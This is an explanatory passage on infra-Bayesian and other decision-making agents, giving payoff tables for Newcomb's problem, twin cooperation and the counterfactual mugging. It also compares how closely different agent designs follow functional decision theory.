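Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, is meant for agents whose world is too complex to be among their hypotheses. Such an agent can leave some uncertainties without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case it considers possible.

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working version for simple one-step problems in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55.

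| Accuracy α | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The agent found the best policy at every accuracy tested. But it knew the payoffs, the accuracy and how the forecast depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent that compared the average value of whole policies would have found the same policy. The experiment shows that a program can choose well once someone has told it how the predictor works. FDT also assumes this knowledge, since Fiona starts with her graph.

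A different experiment tested the worst-case rule itself. The agent chose repeatedly between two gambles, and in "risky" worlds the gamble that usually gave the higher reward occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent expected only 1% to be, the Bayesian agent fell short of the best possible policy by a median of about 610, and the infra-Bayesian agent by about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent expected that proportion, it fell short by 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent by about 40. In this experiment, the worst-case rule was worth using only if the agent had good reason to distrust its probabilities.

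### How much of FDT's advice do these agents follow?

FDT recommends taking one box, cooperating with a twin and paying in the counterfactual mugging. In this table, the bounded-optimal program is the one for an environment that can read it, and the value-based learner is one that keeps exploring and settles on a policy.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Exact twin | Mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
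| Bounded-optimal program | One box | Cooperates | Pays |
| BRIA | One box | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Value-based learner, predictor reads its policy | Both boxes | Defects | Refuses |
| Infra-Bayesian agent, given a model of the predictor | One box | Cooperates | Should pay, but untested |

A BRIA refuses to pay because it aims for the best reward in the current round. Once the coin has landed heads, the prediction that refusing will keep the $100 is always correct. The value-based learner defects against a twin that shares its policy but randomizes independently, because only Nash equilibria are ratifiable there, as Bell and colleagues show. An infra-Bayesian agent should pay because its update rule retains the value of possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, much as UDT does.

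Logical induction isn't in the table because it assigns probabilities but doesn't include a rule for choosing actions. Two agents that use the same logical inductor can choose differently in Newcomb's problem if they use its probabilities in different ways.

The bounded-optimal program and the infra-Bayesian agent come closest to FDT, but both must be given a description of how the predictor responds to the agent. BRIAs don't need this description, but they need many rounds of experience, and their guarantees hold only in the limit. FDT is supposed to advise an agent who meets Newcomb's problem only once. A BRIA in that position can make any choice and still satisfy the criterion, because a single decision has no effect on a long-run average.
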